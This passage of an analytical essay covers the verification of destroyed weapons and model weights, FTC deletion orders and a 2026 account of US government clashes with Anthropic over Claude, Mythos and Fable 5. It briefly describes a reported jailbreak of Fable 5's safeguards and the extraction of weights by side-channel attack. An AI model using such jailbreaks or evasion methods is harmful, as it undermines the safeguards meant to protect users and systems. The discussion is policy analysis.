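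The incentive to seize technology could be weaker than the incentive police have to seize property, because nobody's job depends on the seizure. It could also be stronger, because a county can offset forfeited money by cutting the police budget, whereas Congress has no similar way to offset the advantage of having a powerful model. The incentive also depends largely on whether the agency can buy the same thing. ICE, for example, did not need to seize spyware because a company was willing to sell it.

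## How destruction has been checked, and why AI models are harder

An agency that would gain by keeping a seized technology also has a reason to lie about having destroyed it. Inspectors can check such claims well for chemical weapons and uranium, which exist in measurable amounts, as long as the owner has declared everything it has. Switzerland's attempt to destroy a set of nuclear weapons plans failed even though nobody seems to have cheated. There is no reliable check yet for AI models.

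### How inspectors check a physical stock

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons under the watch of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A member first declares the type, quantity and location of its weapons. Inspectors then count the weapons at the depots and compare the count with the declaration. They also seal the stores so that removing anything between visits leaves a trace. At the destruction plant, inspectors check the weapons against the inventory and watch them being destroyed, in person and with instruments. The convention forbids dumping at sea, so Britain could not have disposed of its tabun that way under its rules.

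Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared chemical weapon, an American munition, on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304.34 metric tonnes and said it would keep monitoring the closure of the last two American plants. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The total covers only what governments declared, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

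Removing a material and converting it to another use can achieve much the same result as destroying it. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had left at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. It was enough for more than 20 bombs. An American team packed the uranium in secret and flew it out that November. The uranium went to Y-12, the complex that later received Libya's centrifuges, and a company in Virginia diluted it to make fuel for commercial reactors.

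Inspectors can easily check the dilution by measuring the result. For example, mixing 1 kilogram of uranium that is 90% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, with 26 kilograms of natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235, gives 27 kilograms at about 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel. Nobody can reverse this without an enrichment plant. The captor gets usable reactor fuel and no longer has the weapons material.

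### What Syria left out

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avoid American air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Because the country was at war, the plan was to destroy most of them elsewhere. Ships took the last of the declared chemicals from the port of Latakia in June 2014, and that summer the crew of the American ship Cape Ray neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous ones at sea.

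The declaration was incomplete. Syria had listed 26 locations, but after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW received information that more than 100 others might have belonged to the programme (Sampson, 2026, *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*). In May 2026 its inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). Sampson adds that they found thousands of pages of documents, as well as bombs of the type used in a March 2017 attack on the town of Ltamenah. That attack took place almost three years after the last declared chemicals had left Syria. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70 munitions and calls the 2013 declaration "a deliberate fraud".

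Destruction then resumed, and in August 2026 an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such verification in Syria since 2014, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs were in a category that covers unfilled munitions and equipment. By then the new government had also reported another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, again under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

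A simple calculation shows how much inspectors depend on being told where to look. Suppose that they suspect 100 sites, that five of these contain weapons, and that they choose *n* sites at random. The chance that they find at least one of the five is

1 − C(95, *n*) / C(100, *n*),

where C(*a*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites out of *a*. If they visit 10 sites, the chance is 42%, and if they visit 30, it is 84%. Finding all five is much harder. Real inspectors don't choose at random, because they have satellite pictures, defectors and documents, but a hostile government can also keep them out or move the weapons. In Syria they reached the hidden sites after a new government had decided to help them. Even then, Syria's ambassador to the United Nations complained that Israeli attacks had impeded some of the searches.

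### Switzerland and the Tinner files

In 2004 Swiss prosecutors began investigating three engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs. They suspected the family of helping to supply Libya's nuclear programme through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In July 2006 the American attorney general told the Swiss justice minister that the files seized from the family included plans for nuclear weapons.

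The United States suggested giving the plans to a country allowed to have nuclear weapons, on terms that would have let Swiss prosecutors consult them. The Swiss cabinet never considered this offer, according to *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by a parliamentary committee, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion. On 14 November 2007 the cabinet instead ordered officials to destroy everything they had seized from the Tinners, because nobody had separated the dangerous papers from the rest in time. The federal police did this under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They finished on 6 June 2008, according to a Federal Criminal Court judgment published by Omnilex.

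Six months later, the prosecutor in charge of the case came across 39 binders of copies in his office's archive. The *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of parliament's oversight committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte), explains how they had survived. In 2006, while copying their final report and its appendices for their own use, the police asked whether the prosecutors wanted a set. Administrative staff accepted, which saved them some copying, and did not tell the prosecutor. Because space was short, they put the binders in the locked archive, where people forgot about them. The officials who gathered the files for destruction in late 2007 missed this set, as well as copies that two federal courts had received during appeals.

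The IAEA's supervisors could confirm that whatever the police brought them was destroyed, but not that the police had brought everything. The forgotten smallpox vials at the American facility were a similar case, in which an honest declaration turned out to be wrong. Copying makes such mistakes more likely, because a copy can end up somewhere with no obvious connection to the original.

The cabinet now asked the IAEA to take the dangerous papers, and the agency refused. In June 2009 it advised that a country without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess such documents. It said a criminal case could justify keeping them for a while, with access limited to people who had to see them, but destroying them would be safest once the case was over. Two weeks later, the cabinet decided to destroy the weapons plans before the trial and replace them with sheets describing what each page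 had contained. The Federal Criminal Court and the oversight committee objected, and the cabinet eventually agreed to wait.

In March 2013, after the Tinner judgments became final, the justice department destroyed the copies in front of IAEA representatives, according to the Département fédéral de justice et police's *Après l’entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013). It gave the IAEA a few documents on uranium enrichment at the agency's request. The department counted 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, but the cabinet's 2009 decision had mentioned 103. Duplicates or stricter sorting might explain the difference.

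Destroying the Swiss files did not eliminate every copy of the designs. The files reportedly included an electronic design for a Pakistani weapon that was also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. The IAEA could have verified, at most, that Switzerland no longer had a copy.

### Was Switzerland right to destroy them?

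The Swiss government argued that the plans might reach "a terrorist organisation or a non-authorised state", and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep them (Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*). The oversight committee called the 2007 decision to destroy them disproportionate. The justice department had known about the plans for 16 months without any serious security alert, and the committee added in its later report that a sovereign state should be able to guard fewer than a hundred pages. The cabinet expected that destroying the evidence would probably end the prosecution, and the investigating judge never saw the originals.

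The committee has the better argument, at least about the rest of the files. The danger came from a small number of pages, and in 2009 an IAEA expert needed only three days to sort through the 39 binders. The original collection was far larger, but the government had more than a year to deal with it. Because of the mistake, the judge received 24 of the rediscovered binders in May 2009, which partly repaired the damage. The case ended in a plea bargain in 2012.

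Destruction can also suit people who have something to hide. One of the binders held information about the Tinners' cooperation with American intelligence, and the cabinet decided to keep the binder out of the criminal case. The first version of that decision listed the binder for destruction, which officials then corrected as an error. Inspectors who witness a file's destruction can confirm that it is gone, but they cannot check that it contained only what the government said it did.

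### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Inspectors can track uranium by accounting for how much there should be. The opening stock, plus what the owner produced, minus what the owner used or destroyed, should equal what is left, and any shortfall is a warning. This method doesn't work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original intact. A 10-gigabit network connection could transfer a terabyte of weights in less than 15 minutes.

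Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training leaves copies on many machines, as well as saved intermediate versions called *checkpoints*, so even an honest developer might miss one. Suppose that training and backups leave 500 copies, and that the developer has a 99.9% chance of finding and deleting each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of deleting them all is

0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 61%,

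so there is a 39% chance that at least one survives. (The numbers are invented, and an early checkpoint would be a much weaker model than the finished one.)

A dishonest developer is harder to catch. Inspectors might ask for tamper-proof records of every copy. But Barnett points out that someone could extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers what a chip is processing from physical signs such as its power use. This would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the developer has the machines. Someone could also have taken a copy before the monitoring began. Inspectors who arrive after training are in a similar position to those in Syria in 2014, except that a hidden copy can fit on a single portable drive.

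Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. He concludes that it would be far easier not to train a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain one afterwards. His argument about copies doesn't depend on that position, though. In the game between two captors, the chance of detecting a stored copy would be close to zero.

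Deleting the weights also leaves the developer with its data, code and staff, much as the physicists at RIKEN kept their knowledge after losing their cyclotrons. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If training a model costs $300 million today, training an equally capable one in a year might therefore cost $5 million to $100 million. Deletion can still be worthwhile because it leaves fewer copies to steal and may delay anyone who has to start again.

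### What the proposed checks would prove

Several techniques could help, but each of them proves something narrower than deletion.

| Check | What it would prove | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill a machine's storage with random data and ask for the data back | That storage has no room for the weights | Storage that the inspector does not know about |
| Keep the weights encrypted and destroy the key | Nobody can read the encrypted copies | A copied key, or weights that someone decrypted earlier |
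| Keep records of training that nobody can alter | Which copies the recorded machines made | Side-channel attacks, and copies made before the records began |
| Compare the chips' work with that of an approved model | Those chips are not running the banned model | Other chips, and copies in storage |
| Switch the chips off and let inspectors watch | Those chips are not running anything | Other chips, and copies in storage |

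Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the first method in 2010 for small devices, calling it a proof of secure erasure. It works because a device that has to store enough random data to fill its memory has no space left for anything else. A data centre is much harder to check. If it has 100,000 terabytes of storage and the inspector fills 99.9% of it, the remaining 100 terabytes could hold 100 copies of a one-terabyte model. To leave no room for a single copy, the inspector would have to fill more than 99.999%, and would also need to know that there was no other storage.

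Destroying the encryption key is already an ordinary way to wipe a disk. It makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten ones, which would have solved Switzerland's problem. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so the inspector must trust that the weights were never readable outside secure hardware.

The last two methods check whether anyone is using the model, rather than trying to prove it was deleted. This is more promising than searching for drives, because a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it. But running the finished model takes only a few GPUs, so inspectors would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett thinks this may be too difficult. Switching chips off is simpler to verify, but their owners could no longer use them for legitimate work.

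The strongest arrangement would probably combine several of these methods, with encryption and monitoring in place before training starts. If a government seizes a finished model from a developer that did not take these precautions, adding them afterwards would not rule out the existence of earlier copies.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has nevertheless ordered companies to delete models to stop them from profiting from data they should not have used. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. In a 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with children's data and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed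 to delete face images and any models built with them, and to tell its suppliers to do the same.

The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, shows how the agency checks compliance. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' face data, and then had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order did not require an inspector to witness the deletion.

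The remedy was still available in 2026, but its legal basis had not been well tested. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest the case, and the other three companies settled, so no court had to rule on an objection to deleting a model. The FTC can also set aside its own orders, as it did in December 2025 with a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on the grounds that the order unduly burdened innovation. That order had not required Rytr to delete a model. Everalbum's order was written to last 20 years.

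A sworn statement is a reasonable check on a company like Everalbum, which could profit from a forbidden model only by selling it or building it into a product. Customers, competitors or former employees might then notice and report it. An intelligence agency could use a model for years without showing it to outsiders, so its sworn statement would be a much weaker check.

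## How the US government restricted and used frontier AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government used Anthropic's most capable models while the Pentagon was trying to remove the company from its supply chain. In June the government restricted two of the models so abruptly that some of its own analysts lost access. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so the government could control who used the models only by giving orders to the company. Some agencies got models that the public could not use, but much of what happened looks more like parts of the government pursuing conflicting aims than a plan to keep a dangerous technology for itself.

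### From a contract dispute to a security label

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

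On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove the products within 180 days, by 2 September.

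Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, gave the department's reasons in a memorandum: Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses, and it could change the model's guardrails and weights. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the role of its technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch.

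Michael's argument depends on both what Anthropic could do and what it might be willing to do. Any developer that trains new versions of a model can change how it behaves, including one that has signed an "all lawful uses" clause. The refusal is therefore evidence only of what Anthropic might be willing to do, and it is some evidence of that because Anthropic had named two uses it would not support. But because Anthropic had named them openly, the military could in principle have used another model for them. The Pentagon answered that the limits were too vague to plan around, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

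### Two courts reach different conclusions

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to fight in two courts. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In her order, Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she said that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle the government to punish its critics. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin concluded the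 government wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the definition covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job, whatever the motive. The two judges accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but pointed out that it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

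Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor openly enforcing the limits in its contract. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts did disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's views, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The label came within a week of the refusal, which supports the majority's account of what set off the dispute. The timing does not explain why the government also banned contractors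 from dealing with Anthropic on non-military matters, since the Pentagon did not need that ban to get a supplier without usage limits.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned in a supporting brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. The Pentagon had said in September that it no longer used Anthropic's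 products.

### How agencies came to use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a month after the designation, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named, to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

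The NSA was one of the others, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop*. Two sources told Axios that the agency was using the model, and one said that its use was spreading in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The sources did not know what the NSA was using it for. Neither the agency nor Anthropic confirmed the report, but several later reports from other outlets also describe NSA access.

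The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products can't explain this, because it gave the department time to stop using tools it already had, and Mythos Preview came out after the designation. If the report is right, part of the department adopted a new and more powerful product from a supplier the department had called a danger.

Civilian agencies also wanted the model. Some asked the Office of Management and Budget, which said it was looking into the matter. In April, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive. An unnamed administration official told Axios that "all the intel agencies use Anthropic" and that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to. The Department of Energy worried about attacks on the electricity grid and had little reason to care about Anthropic's ban on autonomous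 weapons. But another official accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to find friends in the government.

By 19 May, government lawyers were defending Anthropic's supply chain risk designation in court while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The contrast sharpened in June. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, as Miller (2026) reported two days later in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. That same day, Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos for cyberattacks and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

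The claim about offensive operations is the most important in these reports, but the evidence for it is weaker than for NSA access in general. Project Glasswing was meant for scanning one's own network. If the NSA used the model to attack other people's networks, it would be using the same ability that had led Anthropic to keep the model from the public. The engineers' presence, if the report is right, would also suggest that the NSA needed the developer's skill as well as its product, much as the Allies needed the German operators of the captured radio receivers in 1945.

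### The refusal to add 70 companies

The White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about 50 organisations already had access, including the NSA. White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

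If computing capacity was short, new users would have competed with the agencies for it, giving any agency that relied on the model a practical reason to keep them out. For example, if 50 organisations shared a fixed amount of computing equally, each would get 2%. With 120 organisations, each would get about 0.8%, though real users do not share equally.

The Next Web's further claim that the government had "apparently sought to monopolise" the model's abilities for its own use is too strong, because dozens of other organisations already had the model and kept it. The government also had a security reason to object, since The Next Web itself reports that a breach, whose details were unclear, had made officials more anxious about adding users. The refusal also did not last. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that by late June, after weeks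 of work with the government and others, Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That was more than the 120 or so that the rejected plan would have produced.

### The directive of 12 June

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with tasks such as hacking.

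At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that cited national security authorities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the directive required the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown, and it did not apply to the company's other models. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying.

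A rough calculation shows why a company might do that. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 million of them were foreign nationals and that a hastily built nationality check blocked 99.9% of those. The other 100,000 would still have access, and each could count as a violation. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to assess users' nationality.

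Anthropic and the government disagreed about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do things that its safeguards are supposed to prevent. The government's side is known mainly from Anthropic's description. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5. The company had received only verbal evidence, and said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

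Anthropic objected that a demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company admitted that someone probably would eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could monitor them closely enough to stop abuse quickly. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to justify withdrawing a model, no developer could release a new one.

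Anthropic's best argument is its comparison with other models, since withdrawing Fable 5 would do little to stop attackers who could get the same help elsewhere. But the demonstration showed only the minimum the method could do. The same request might have found more serious flaws in more important software, and attackers can also use a list of flaws made for repair. Anthropic had commercial reasons to play down this risk. The government may have had better evidence than it shared, but officials need to show some of their evidence if they want others to accept such a decision. By Anthropic's account, they had shown almost none.

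The directive also did not fit the stated problem well. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is also weak evidence about Mythos 5, from which Anthropic had already deliberately removed some safeguards. The terms make more sense as an attempt to keep the underlying model's abilities from foreigners, a common aim of export controls. In that case, the jailbreak was a reason to act against the public version, but perhaps not the only reason for the directive.

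### Who kept access and who lost it

The directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so organisations that had Mythos Preview could continue to use it. Parts of the NSA therefore lost the newer model, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had full access to Mythos Preview. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that CISA had gained this access about a week earlier but still had no clear guidance from the White House.

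| User | Access after 12 June | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public customers | No Fable 5, but Anthropic's other public models still available | Anthropic's public statement |
| Organisations in Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview, which the directive did not name | Inferred from Anthropic's statement |
| CISA | Full access to Mythos Preview | Unnamed sources, reported by DiMolfetta |
| Some NSA analysts | Lost Mythos 5, but the agency may have kept earlier versions | Two unnamed sources, reported by Defense One |
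| NSA teams that test the security of internal networks | No longer had Mythos | One unnamed official, quoted second-hand by Defense One |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The official said the teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, but that programme began with Mythos Preview, which the directive did not restrict. Perhaps the teams had moved to Mythos 5 under the same arrangement, or the official was being imprecise.

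The same official also disputed a claim by Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner had said that the NSA's director told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist repeated the remark, and it spread widely. Its defence editor later wrote that, according to the official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorised test of internal networks. The official's account clarifies what kind of operation it was, but does not establish how well the model did. Such tests would be a valuable defensive use, and the government's own restriction apparently interrupted them.

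In March the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might cut off a model the military depended on. The D.C. Circuit later called the prospect of models "shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations "deeply sobering". However, the only sudden loss of access reported in 2026 followed a government order.

### How access returned

Approved partners regained access on 26 June, two weeks after the directive, and the government later lifted the restrictions. The public waited longer for access than the agencies and approved companies did. By November Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.2.

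Like Anthropic, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, to selected users first. A limited release like this is less disruptive than a recall because nobody has yet built work around the model. Anthropic had itself chosen to start Project Glasswing with a limited release, which suggests that such a release does not necessarily mean a government wants the model for itself.

The government had begun to set up a more regular procedure before the June directive. Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June, led to a framework for reviewing models, but the government has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials would treat a narrow jailbreak of another company's model as they treated the one in Fable 5. The government similarly did not publish the rules of its equities review for software flaws until seven years after that review began. In its June statement, Anthropic had said that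 the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The NSA also wanted access to all models. There is a good safety argument for this, since the government can't judge a model's dangers without testing it. One of the unnamed officials had told Axios in April that the government had "a responsibility to evaluate every model". But people who test a model's ability to break into computers also learn how useful it would be for their own operations. An agency that conducts such operations has a stake in the result that a purely civilian tester would not.

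### Did the government keep the models for itself?

The NSA, the agency with perhaps the most obvious use for Mythos 5, lost at least some of its access to the model. Officials would presumably have prevented this if they had restricted the June models in order to reserve them for the government. The loss could have been an oversight, as the destruction of the Japanese cyclotrons seems to have been, but even an oversight would be evidence against a careful plan. The directive gave the government nothing new and reduced both its access and the public's.

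The order in which users regained access fits the pattern better, but it is weak evidence. A government that wanted to exploit a model would give its agencies and chosen companies access before the public, but so would a cautious regulator that wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers got the same tool. The two would differ in how the agencies then used the model. The reported offensive operations suggest exploitation, but they predate the directive, and the evidence for them is a second-hand report. Public evidence of defensive work is stronger, though agencies also have more reason to talk about it.

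The Pentagon's designation differs from most of the earlier cases because the wish to use the technology came first. The United States judged Libya's centrifuges dangerous, took them, and later found a use for them. With Claude, the department was already a customer, wanted permission to use the model without the company's limits, and called the company a security risk after Anthropic refused. The department apparently would have been content with the same model if Anthropic had agreed. This looks more like putting pressure on a supplier than seizing a dangerous technology.

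Anthropic did not give in, but this kind of pressure may still work on other developers. Henderson had this concern about whichever company replaced Anthropic. A developer that has watched a competitor lose billions of dollars might drop a usage limit before anyone asks it to.

The government's complaints were also in tension. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic's limits might stop the military from using Claude, while the government apparently issued the June directive because it feared Fable 5's safeguards were too weak. Both complaints could be reasonable, because the first was about the government's own uses and the second about misuse by outsiders. Meeting both would favour a model that refuses outsiders and obeys officials. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and a restricted set of users, already partly fit that description.

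Agencies may have learned that access through a company can disappear within hours, either because the company objects to a use or because another part of the government orders it cut off. Having its own copy of the weights would better protect an agency from a company's objections, and perhaps from such orders, so agencies have a reason to want one. There is no public evidence that any agency asked Anthropic for a copy in 2026.

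## Legal powers over a frontier model and what its seizure would yield

An American agency that wanted its own copy of a frontier model in 2026 would have struggled to find a law that clearly entitled it to one. Most existing powers let a government stop a service or get better access to it, but leave the weights on the company's servers. Taking the weights would probably require a new statute or an untested reading of an old one. A seized copy would lose much of its advantage within months unless the people who built the model kept improving it.

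### Powers to stop distribution

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department uses these rules to control exports of goods, software and technical information. They also cover *deemed exports*, in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

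Officials might treat the weights, the model's answers or remote use of the model as an export. The weights fit the rules best, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put them on the control list, but President Trump rescinded that rule. Most customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. The company might need some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

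A model's answers are harder to classify. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking such answers. Rozenshtein thinks it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they were.

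It is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law went that far, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to confirm a power that an agency already claims. Either way, export controls only limit who else may have the technology and do not give the government a copy.

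The European Commission has a power written specifically for AI. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, as the Commission published it in April 2026, lets it request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can also request measures to reduce a serious risk that it has found in an evaluation. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. The 2024 act set fines for ignoring a request at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in late July, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

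Withdrawing a model would not give the Commission a copy either. The act lets it examine a model to evaluate it, which is different from owning the model or using it for its own purposes. A recall would also have little effect on weights a developer had already published.

### Demanding supply

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, comes closer to giving the government a model. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to invoke the act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms. The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the law's reach depends on what the government demands.

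The act's best-established power lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. With an AI company, this would give the government quicker access to the service that other customers already use. The act also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since.

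If the Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. A federal regulation normally lets companies reject orders for an item they do not supply. Courts might also hesitate, as a magistrate judge in New York did when the FBI wanted Apple's help to unlock an iPhone, although the government relied on a weaker law in that case. If a company's training choices count as expression, forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

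A demand for the weights would fall somewhere between these two, and no court has settled how to treat such a demand. The weights already exist, so the company would not have to make anything, but a developer that sells only access could plausibly argue that they are an item it does not supply.

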